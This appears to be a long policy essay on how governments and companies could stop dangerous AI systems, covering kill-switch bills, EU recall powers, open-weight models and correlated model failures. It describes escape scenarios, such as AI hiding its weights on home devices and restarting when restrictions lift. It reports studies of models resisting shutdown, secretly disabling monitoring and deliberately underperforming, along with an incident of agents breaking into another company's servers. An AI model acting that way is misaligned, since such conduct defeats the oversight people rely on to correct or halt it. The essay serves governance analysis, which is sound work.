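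Responses fall into three classes of severity. Class 0 is limited to disrupting a single data centre. Class 1 restricts computing, networks or robots more widely. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power and industrial production, which would probably cut off food, water or medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 for an imminent loss of human power over the future.

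Like chip registers and limits on clusters, Class 1 works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. That is most likely during what Gruetzemacher calls the *self-exfiltration window*, the short period after a capable system has escaped but before it has set up spare copies elsewhere. A response that takes weeks, such as waiting for chip licences to expire, would probably come too late.

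The categories are harder to apply during an incident than in a plan. People may not know whether they can regain control until they try, so officials would still need something to try in a case that looks impossible. Gruetzemacher also counts gradual dependence on AI as an accident, and a circuit breaker is poorly suited to that. If a country has slowly handed its hospitals and power grid to AI and lost the staff who used to run them, an automatic stop would itself cause a disaster.

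An AI could also return after it has been contained. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has hidden pieces of its weights on thousands of home devices, together with a small program that monitors the news for signs that governments are lifting their restrictions. The program then slowly restarts the model across the same devices. He thinks Vermeer's hunter software would be more useful after containment than in the first emergency, because the software cannot immediately cut an AI off from the computers, networks and power it depends on. The surest way to prevent a restart is to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the computers and network equipment. He doubts that governments would do either unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

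## Who can order a shutdown, and whom the order reaches

The US government used export law to have Claude Fable 5 stopped in June 2026. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote afterwards that Washington had improvised with a blunt trade instrument that left no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. The companies had the technical means to stop the model and did so within hours. But no American law written for AI emergencies settled who could give such an order, or on what evidence.

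A law of that kind needs six parts:

1. A duty to keep the capability. Officials gain nothing by ordering a company to use a switch that it never built or never tested.
2. A trigger, meaning the event or evidence that permits an order.
3. An authority that may give the order.
4. A recipient who can comply, which a developer cannot do alone if someone else controls the machines.
5. Verification that the recipient has complied.
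6. An appeal, in case the authority is wrong.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before the U.S. Congress, has all six. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules for the largest AI companies. Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

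- stop inference;
- end users' access to the model;
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk;
- shut the model down.

The bill does not define "shut down" or mention training. An order to stop inference would interrupt training by trial and reward, because the model learns from output it produces. The order would not obviously cover the long first stage of training, which uses existing text.

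The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, matched to how severe and immediate the danger is. These could include slowing the model's output, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. Requiring that last measure would make rollback a legal duty, but the Secretary would only have to consider it. If the rules left it out, a company could have a working off switch without having a replacement ready.

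The government's emergency power depends on a *covered incident*, which means any of the following outside structured testing:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with it.
2. Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
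4. A loss-of-control scenario, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a model that changes its own safety restrictions without permission and one that gains access to its own weights.

Three of the four require no damage. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, has a much higher threshold. Under the law, an incident is catastrophic if at least 50 people die, it involves chemical or biological weapons, or theft or damage exceeds $1 billion, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

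The Secretary can give an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident has already occurred. This makes the emergency power narrower than some of its supporters suggest. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, describing a government able to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only in the passage on milder measures that companies might have to be able to take.

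Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the events of June and July 2026, but neither event fits the bill's definition well. In June, Amazon's researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and the model did what they asked. It caused no known damage and pursued no goal of its own. The July agents did pursue goals that OpenAI had not intended, but they began inside an evaluation, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing. The government could argue that the agents had left the test once they were on Hugging Face's servers, while OpenAI could argue that the test was still running. Congress could settle this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

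Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and the records of the model's operation, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify compliance through audits, operating data, on-site inspections or other forensic work. Such a check could have helped in July, when OpenAI reported that its research model's family had been shut down, then found another saved version six days later.

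Preserving the weights keeps the evidence, but it also means they can still be stolen. If the incident is a model trying to obtain its own weights, the preserved file contains what the model was trying to obtain, and the bill sets no standard for storing that file.

Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If OpenAI's 15 days had started with the alert of June 27, its report would have been due on July 12, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face.

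A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. If Anthropic's June order had come under this procedure, the company would have had an answer by June 19, twelve days before Fable 5 returned. A company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The first appeal would go to the official who gave the order, which is a weakness. The bill also has no rule on when an order ends.

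Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its model would lose a year's revenue after 25 days of defiance. A company that earned $20 billion a year would take in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the maximum fine and still make more than by stopping. The Secretary could also have the Attorney General sue, and defying a court is riskier than paying a fine.

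### Who counts as a "covered entity"

The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. To be a *covered entity*, a company must operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and make the system available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer or run a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

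Most single-site systems fall outside this definition. A hospital's small model costs too little to develop. A bank that spent $200 million on a model for its own traders would also fall outside it, because the bank offers the model to nobody else. It is less clear whether the definition covers OpenAI's research model. No outsider could use that model, and Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. But OpenAI sells other models, and the definition of the technology depends only on development cost, so the government could argue that an order may reach any sufficiently expensive model a covered company runs.

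The definition fits a multi-cloud service best. The developer operates the model, sells access to it and earns money from it. A large cloud company that hosts the model may meet the same tests, so the Secretary could send orders to both. Ordering the host would help because only the host can end the instances on its machines. A smaller host would receive no order, so the developer would have to rely on its contract with that host.

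The revenue test may leave new models uncovered. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the government acted, and it had earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate system, no model can be covered in the year of its release, however capable it is. If all of a developer's models count together, a new one is covered from its first day. The bill doesn't specify how to count them, but the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could settle the question then.

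With an open-weight model, there may be nobody who can be ordered to shut it down. A developer that only publishes the weights may not offer a hosted service and may earn little from the model directly. People who download the model for their own use don't offer it to anyone. Companies that sell access to it may each earn less than $500 million. A developer that also runs a large paid service is covered, but it can stop only its own instances.

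When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies make weights available, and could extend the definitions to developers of open-weight models. Wider definitions would not give those developers the ability to stop every copy, so a rule requiring it would in effect forbid publication. Congress should decide that openly instead of leaving it to a definition. Ted Lieu seems to have had closed-weight models in mind. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), his office quotes him telling CNBC that the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

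### California's vetoed bill and the European power to recall

California's legislature faced the same problem in 2024. Its Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* recalls. "Full shutdown" meant stopping three things: the training of a covered model, any covered model the developer controlled, and any derivatives the developer controlled. (A derivative is a modified version, such as one that someone has trained further.)

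This definition covered training, which the federal bill does not mention. Developers would have had no duty to shut down copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines. Companies that operated large computing clusters would have had a separate duty to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model. That duty could have covered some downloaded copies on rented hardware, but not those on private servers.

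Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. R Street Institute's *California’s AI contradiction* quotes his objection to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems. The think tank accuses him of having since abandoned that position.

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. It can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3 per cent is $600 million, which equals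 30 days of the maximum American penalty. The article sets no timetable for emergencies, so the procedure suits a fault that people can discuss for weeks better than it suits agents that are already attacking someone.

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, and the definitions presumably carry over to models. Withdrawal aims to keep a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall aims to get a product back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. An open-weight model can be withdrawn, at least in part, because the provider and hosting sites can remove their copies of the file.

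An open-weight model can be recalled only because recall is defined by what a measure aims to do, so the provider is obliged only to try. The provider could publish a warning, ask every holder it knows of to delete the model, and offer a corrected version. The Commission could verify these steps, but nobody could tell it how many copies were still running. Article 93 is addressed to the provider, so an authority that wanted more would need separate powers over hosting sites, cloud companies and the holders themselves.

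### Three answers to who should hold the switch

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave the decision to the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch and make the developer responsible for using it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On September 16, 2026, Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected that proposal as a further delay. No later Senate action on the bill was known as of early December.

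The developer knows its systems best and can act within minutes. But it loses revenue when it shuts a model down, and a company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage may rationally keep a dangerous model running. OpenAI's responders kept one running on June 27 without any such motive, because they misjudged what they saw. A law that leaves the decision entirely to the company corrects neither the financial incentive nor the risk of misjudgment.

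Lieu's bill leaves the switch with the company but lets the federal government order its use. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says officials would get no direct access to developers' servers. Congress's official record lists the bill as H.R. 9917, and on November 26 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in January, when unfinished bills lapse. If that fails, he will be in a good position to try again, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on November 18 and Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. President Donald Trump is the larger obstacle. He has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and the accord he signed with technology executives in September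 is voluntary.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could act before an incident and could suspend or restrict training, neither of which the Kill Switch Act clearly allows.

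California is considering a state power to use if the company fails. On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes to state law within two months. One proposal was a kill switch, with an independent organisation continuing to check that it works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The order did not require any company to install one. Five days later, Newsom named the four people who would advise on the recommendations (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

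Their report appeared on November 16. Under its proposal, state officials could halt a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They could use this power when the developer "cannot or will not" contain the system, Saxena writes in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, and investigate every case afterwards. The federal bill has no equivalent of those last two duties.

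CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also recommended cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would have to demonstrate that they could shut their models down. Because auditors want AI companies to keep working with them, the panel suggested that the state might assign auditors instead of letting the companies hire them.

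None of this is law yet. Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7. A federal law might also limit what they can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting requirements, though according to a summary one of its sponsors issued on November 19, stricter state laws would stand.

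| Part of a stop | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU AI Act, Article 93 | California proposals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep the capability | Four abilities, including shutdown | Full shutdown of what the developer controls | None in the article | Developer must demonstrate it |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Conditions the developer sets out in its own plan | The Commission finds action necessary and appropriate | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control |
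| Authority | Secretary of Homeland Security | The developer | European Commission | State officials |
| Recipient | Large companies that sell access | Developers, with a separate duty on computing clusters | The provider | Large developers |
| Appeal | To the Secretary, then a federal court | Ordinary courts | EU courts | A court, while the order stays in force |

### Finding the company to order

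To use any of these powers, officials must know whose model is causing the trouble. OpenAI took four days to connect its agents with the attack that Hugging Face announced in July 2026. During that time, an official with all the powers in Lieu's bill would not have known which company to order.

RAND simulated a meeting of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions. Players had to respond to cyberattacks before they knew who was behind them, and their choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. Officials who blame a hostile state will think about deterrence and retaliation, but if an AI is acting on its own, they may need that state's help to shut down copies on its territory. Retaliating on a wrong guess would make that help much less likely. The exercise shows how informed people reason under pressure, but it doesn't establish what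 a president would do.

Several companies may also need orders at once, because an agent can switch from one developer's model to another's. Lieu's bill directs an order to the company whose system caused the incident. A second company whose model takes over the work may not have had a covered incident of its own. The bill requires companies to report to the government but not to warn one another, and the first company may be reluctant to give a competitor the details needed to recognise the agent. RAND's preparedness report, by Somani and colleagues, treats detection, escalation and containment as work that governments and developers have to plan together.

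Borders also limit whom an order reaches. The US government can order an American company to shut down its machines in Stockholm, because the company can switch them off from anywhere, but it cannot compel a Chinese company that runs an open-weight model in China. The country that suffers the harm may have no power to order a shutdown. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian medical services portal in June 2026, and Australia learned of it from OpenAI almost three months later. If the agent had still been running, Australian officials would have had to ask OpenAI or the US government to stop it.

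### Objections and safeguards

False alarms are likely because real emergencies are rare. Suppose that one occurs on one day in 1,000, that monitors catch 99 per cent of them, and that the monitors also raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. The share of alarms that are real is

0.001 × 0.99 / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09,

or about one in eleven. These rates are invented, but they show why even a good monitor should not automatically shut down a service that millions of people use. Graduated measures reduce the cost of a mistake, since officials can slow a model or block one account while they investigate. The federal bill also avoids many false alarms by waiting until an incident has occurred. For a model that could do catastrophic harm in a few hours, that safeguard costs too much, and California's trigger is the better one, provided that courts can act quickly when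 officials misuse it.

Political misuse is a more serious worry. A government could call a company's model dangerous because it disliked the company, and the public might be unable to judge the claim if the evidence were secret. Lieu's bill addresses this with a written definition of an incident, a report to Congress on each order, and judicial review. These improve on the June order, whose letter did not specify the danger. But the Secretary could change by rule who is covered, the report to Congress has no deadline, and the non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from disclosure laws. A short automatic expiry, with a judge's approval required to extend the order, would limit the damage from a bad order more reliably than an appeal to the official who gave it.

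An attacker might also use the shutdown switch. Leaving each switch with its own company avoids creating one target that could disable every model in the country, which is a good reason not to give officials direct access to the servers. But an attacker could still forge an order or break into one company's controls. OpenAI's Control Room stops model output if it fails, which is the safe choice against a runaway agent, but a saboteur could halt OpenAI's research by disabling Control Room. The federal bill has no procedure for authenticating an order. California's proposed independent checks could include one, though the inspectors' own access would then need protection.

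The hardest objection to answer may be that a shutdown would harm people who depend on the model. Rand Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under Lieu's thresholds, almost no doctors would. But if the software relies on a covered model, a shutdown order against the model's developer stops the software too. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when making the rules, and might require the developer to offer an earlier version. No provision requires hospitals to find out beforehand whether that version can check prescriptions.

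## Does keeping AI in one place make it easier to stop?

A shutdown is complete only if everyone who runs the model stops it, so many people expect AI to be easier to stop when fewer people control it. Barnett and colleagues think it is technically relatively straightforward to shut down systems that run only in data centres. They are more pessimistic about shutting down many copies on home computers or on a network of hijacked machines.

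### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that each operator of a faulty model has a 0.99 probability of stopping it in time, and that no operator's success affects another's. If n operators run the model, the probability that all of them stop is

0.99^n.

The table also gives the probability of a less demanding result, in which the operators that stop together account for at least 95 per cent of use, assuming that all operators have equal shares.

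| Operators | Probability that all stop | Probability that at least 95 per cent of use stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | Almost 1 |

With a thousand operators, about ten will fail to shut down on average, so a complete stop is very unlikely. But if stopping 95 per cent of use is enough, a thousand operators are safer than one. More than 50 of them would have to fail before the shutdown fell short of that target, whereas if a single operator runs everything, one failure leaves it all running.

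Whether ending 95 per cent of the use is enough depends on the harm. If a chatbot flatters its users, the harm grows roughly with use, so ending 95 per cent of it prevents most of the harm. If a model can help design a pathogen, one remaining server may be enough to cause a disaster. The result also assumes that traffic is split equally. If one cloud company carries 40 per cent of the traffic and fails to stop the model, the 95 per cent target can't be met.

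Real operators are seldom independent. AWS withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because Anthropic asked it to, and an instruction that everyone obeys can make a stop by several companies almost as likely as a stop by one. But operators who depend on the same thing can also fail together. Suppose a thousand operators each run one copy and each have a 99% chance of stopping it. If they act independently, the probability that all of them stop is about 0.00004, and about ten copies are left running nearly every time. If they all rely on one warning service that works 99% of the time, and stop whenever it warns them, that probability rises to 0.99, but when the service fails, all thousand copies keep running. The average number of failures is ten in both cases.

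A 0.99 probability of complying is also too high for some operators. Someone who wants to exploit the fault will not comply, so the probability that everyone complies is zero, however reliable the others are. For open-weight models, this matters more than the number of operators.

The figure may also be too generous for a single company. A company that would act on only half of its real alarms is as likely to achieve a complete stop as 69 independent operators who each succeed 99% of the time. Keeping AI in one place can therefore make up for a fairly unreliable operator, but not for one that refuses to act at all.

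Separate operators have sometimes worked together without anyone to command them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of Conficker, a self-copying program that began to spread across the internet in November 2008. Antivirus companies, service providers and the organisations that register internet domain names cooperated to contain it. The group couldn't compel its members, who would have left if it had tried. Perez examined forty AI laws and other governance documents and found none that requires the companies behind a single AI agent to cooperate in stopping it.

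### The same fault, confirmed at noon

Suppose that 2,000 companies have used a model to write software for six months. Because of a hidden fault, one in 500 of the programs it writes includes an account that lets in anyone who types a certain phrase. The developer's researchers then confirm that the fault is in the weights and that last year's version doesn't have it. The developer's options depend on whether it runs every instance in one building, offers the model through its own platform and three clouds, or has published the weights.

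By one o'clock, the single-site developer can have ended every instance and counted them. The multi-cloud developer can have closed its own platform and asked the three hosts to do the same, but some of them may still be serving the model. In June 2026, Anthropic and AWS published their notices about four hours after the government's order. The open-weight developer can take down its own copy of the file and publish a warning.

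That warning creates a risk the other two developers don't face. Attackers who read it can run the weights on their own machines until they find the phrase, then use it on every company that hasn't seen the warning. A developer that controls all the instances can stop the instances before explaining the fault, although companies with faulty programs still need to hear about it before attackers do.

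By noon on Wednesday, the single-site developer could be serving last year's version and searching for saved copies of the faulty one. That search may take a while, since OpenAI needed ten days from its first alert to find the last saved version of its research model. The three cloud hosts could have withdrawn the model and reported how many instances they ended, and the developer could have tested every name and region. Hosting sites and large cloud companies could have removed the open-weight model, and many careful users will have switched to something else, but nobody knows what share of its use remains.

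After a month, most of the work is on the software the model wrote, because stopping the model does not remove the accounts it added. If the single-site developer has kept its records, it can search six months of output and write to each affected customer. On a multi-cloud service, four companies hold those records and may have kept them for different periods. Each holder of the open weights has to search its own programs. Other people may have built new models from the faulty one, and some of these will have the same fault but a different name.

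The scores below are judgements about this invented case.

| Measure | Single-site system | Multi-cloud service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Good: within an hour | Fair: within a day | Poor: some copies still run after a month |
| Completeness | Good: the developer can count every instance | Good after a day, once the hosts report | Poor: unknown throughout |
| Persistence | Fair: a forgotten copy could bring the model back | Fair: four companies could have forgotten copies | Poor: any holder can restart it |
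| Reversibility of effects | Fair: one set of records shows who is affected | Fair to poor: four sets of records | Poor: each holder has to search alone |
| Harm to those who depend on it | Poor for the first day, then fair | Poor for the first day, then fair | Good: holders choose when to stop |

The open-weight model does best on the last measure largely because many copies of it are still running. On the other four measures, having fewer operators works better. But this comparison assumes that the developer believes the researchers and wants to act, that customers can manage without the model for a day, and that the model does nothing to prevent the stop.

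### When the operator or the system is the problem

Customers may not be able to manage without the system. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can have the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but still find it very hard to do so because it has no other way to do the work. Barnett expects restraint to become politically harder as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI. There is some evidence for this. More than a hundred executives protested within two days of losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were only three days old. Nobody has had to stop a system that ran a country's hospitals, so how much harder that would be is conjecture.

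Running copies of a model in many places does not remove the risk of depending on that one model. If a thousand hospitals each run their own copy and the model recommends wrong doses, all thousand need a replacement. Separate copies let the hospitals switch one at a time, which is useful, but patients remain at risk at hospitals that have not yet switched.

There is better evidence that a single operator can fail to act. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue, and nobody outside the company could overrule them. Companies also have financial reasons to delay. A model could also deceive its operator. Perez cites controlled tests in which models secretly disabled their monitoring and denied it, or deliberately did badly when researchers tested them for dangerous abilities.

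A government might also capture the operator and use the system for its own ends. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that governments use for surveillance and military targeting. It finds that centralised ones suit authoritarian rule because fewer institutions can veto or restrain them. Russia's Sfera system, for example, is exempt from legal oversight of biometric systems. But dispersed systems can be harder to dismantle as a whole, as with Flock Safety's licence-plate readers, which are a loose collection of separate deployments with no central decision-maker. These findings concern other kinds of AI, so applying them to advanced general-purpose models is an inference, though a reasonable one.

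Perez's records of actual harm suggest that the number of operators only partly explains why AI is hard to stop. Two language models from different companies coded 1,213 incidents for the study, and in about 80 per cent of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked the legal authority in cases such as fraud and deepfakes, and mostly lacked the technical capacity in cases involving agents. Putting a system under one company's control does not automatically provide either.

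One very capable system might resist shutdown better than any of many weaker ones. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar argument, but it remains conjecture. Experiments have shown only that some models resist shutdown in some settings. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and, partway through, told them that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found ways to keep answering in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. With an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

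In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophes. The task was harmless, there was only one study, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from one model. A Google DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply. Less reassuringly, Perez mentions that most models in the original study resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules.

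It is an open question whether a single strong system would be harder to stop than a large group of weaker ones. None of these experiments compared the two, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that working in a large group can also help agents get round controls, because the agents made progress by sharing messages and files.

### One dominant system or many services

An older version of this debate predates such systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted two possible results of developing machines much more intelligent than people. One is a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a world government or an AI. The other is a *multipolar* outcome, in which several powers remain and none can control the rest. Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely if AI improved very quickly, because the leading project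 could pull far ahead of its rivals.

A single leading AI project gives people one place to intervene while they control it, but that advantage may not last. If the project's system became a singleton that people did not control, nobody outside it would have the power to intervene. Bostrom also described a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak so that people don't stop it, then acts against them once it is strong. In that case, people might not notice that they had lost their advantage. Bostrom did not consider a multipolar world safe either, because competition could push living standards down and one power might still defeat the others later.

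K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, questioned whether advanced AI had to be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many systems each do a limited task with limited time and resources. One might design circuits, another might test the designs, and others might help people develop new services. Together they could do the work people expect of a superintelligent agent, without any one system pursuing its own goal across the whole world. People could then withdraw a faulty service and keep the rest.

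Drexler also expected services to check one another's work. He argued that people could prevent them from colluding by giving them different training, knowledge and tasks, and by restricting communication between them.

Today's industry only partly resembles Drexler's picture. Companies sell many AI services, but they build many of them on a few general-purpose models. A customer-service agent, a coding assistant and a security monitor may look like separate services to their users but run on the same model, in which case withdrawing that model stops all three. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also did not meet Drexler's conditions, since most of the activity came from one research model and the agents had found a way to communicate. The incident is therefore weak evidence against his theory, but it shows why the conditions matter.

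### When the replacements share the fault

The practical case for dispersal is that people can tolerate a partial stop. If ten hospitals use ten different systems and one system fails, the other nine hospitals can continue and perhaps take some of the affected hospital's patients. This works only if the systems do not all fail for the same reason.

Using diverse AI systems makes small failures more frequent but total failures far rarer. Suppose ten hospitals each use a model with a 5 per cent chance of containing a hidden fault that produces wrong doses. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one hospital is affected is 40 per cent, but the chance that all ten are is only about one in ten trillion. If the hospitals all run copies of the same weights, the chance that any hospital is affected falls to 5 per cent, but any fault would affect all ten.

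Copies of one model provide none of that diversity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that institutions' errors become perfectly correlated when they all use the same model. If the fault is in the weights, everyone therefore has it, as they would with one central system, but many separate operators have to shut down their copies.

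Scattered copies protect against other problems, such as a power cut or a bad instruction in one hospital's harness. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish redundancy that can keep essential services going during a shutdown from extra instances of the dangerous process, which make it harder to interrupt.

Using different models helps, but less than the number of brands would suggest, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had guessed among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against an expected 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more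 similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If that pattern continues, the most accurate replacements will also be the most likely to repeat the original model's mistakes.

Similar results have appeared in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would have. Combining five models by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had been independent. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of AI agents that wrote and reviewed code reduced security flaws by up to half overall. But some flaws became more common from one round to the next, and many of these were shared by different models.

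One source of shared faults is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how many different attacks it takes to break a given share of a group of models. If k attacks are enough for a group of M models, the score is

k/M.

A score of 0.05 for a group of 20 means that a single attack was enough to break most of the group. Researchers trained 20 different image classifiers on labels from the same teacher model. After this training, fewer attacks could break most of the group, although the success rate against individual models had barely changed. Testing each model separately would therefore have missed the new weakness. Groups of language models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 or a Claude model also had lower estimated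 scores than the original groups. A hospital that changes suppliers to escape a fault may be buying another model trained on the same teacher's output, which could have the same fault.

These studies are strong enough evidence to reject the assumption that models fail completely independently, but they do not give the probability that a replacement has the same serious fault. Choosing the same wrong answer in a quiz is much less serious than sharing a hidden tendency to help attackers. Two models may also fail together because a question is hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on what researchers expect independent models to do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing how models behave instead of counting suppliers. An operator can make this comparison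 before it needs a replacement.

### Concentration of power

An arrangement that lets a few people stop AI may also let them decide who can use it and for what. The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, which wants governments to build a worldwide off switch, considers this danger in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), where it rates the risks of four possible futures. One of these risks is harmful lock-in, in which the world becomes stuck with bad values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

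| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An international off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| A US national project that seeks control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states that threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

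These ratings are the team's own judgements, but they show that even strong supporters of an off switch do not regard concentration as safe in itself. The national project would have the fewest control points, and the team says it could centrally apply safeguards and limit the spread of AI. Yet the team rates the project's risk of lock-in higher than that of today's more scattered industry. The team prefers an off switch that many countries build together, but still gives that option a medium risk of lock-in.

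Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued instead for open models in a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that they would keep power out of the hands of a few companies. He also thought wide deployment would be safer because larger organisations could use AI to check smaller bad actors. Meta had a commercial interest in open models, as the letter acknowledged, but the concern about power is reasonable. The order of June 2026 showed how quickly one government could cut off foreign users from a closed model.

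Zuckerberg's safety argument relies on some power staying concentrated, because larger organisations can check smaller ones only if they have more computing power. Publishing weights doesn't change who owns the data centres. It takes away a developer's power to cut people off, but does much less to reduce the advantages of a company that can run a million instances when others can run twenty.

The two sides also disagree about whether defence can keep up with attack. The MIRI team discusses a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, to invest heavily in technologies that help society withstand the misuse of AI. The team is pessimistic because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to use than to defend against. If defence can keep up, people can live with models that nobody can recall, but otherwise one sufficiently dangerous release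 could outweigh all the political benefits of openness.

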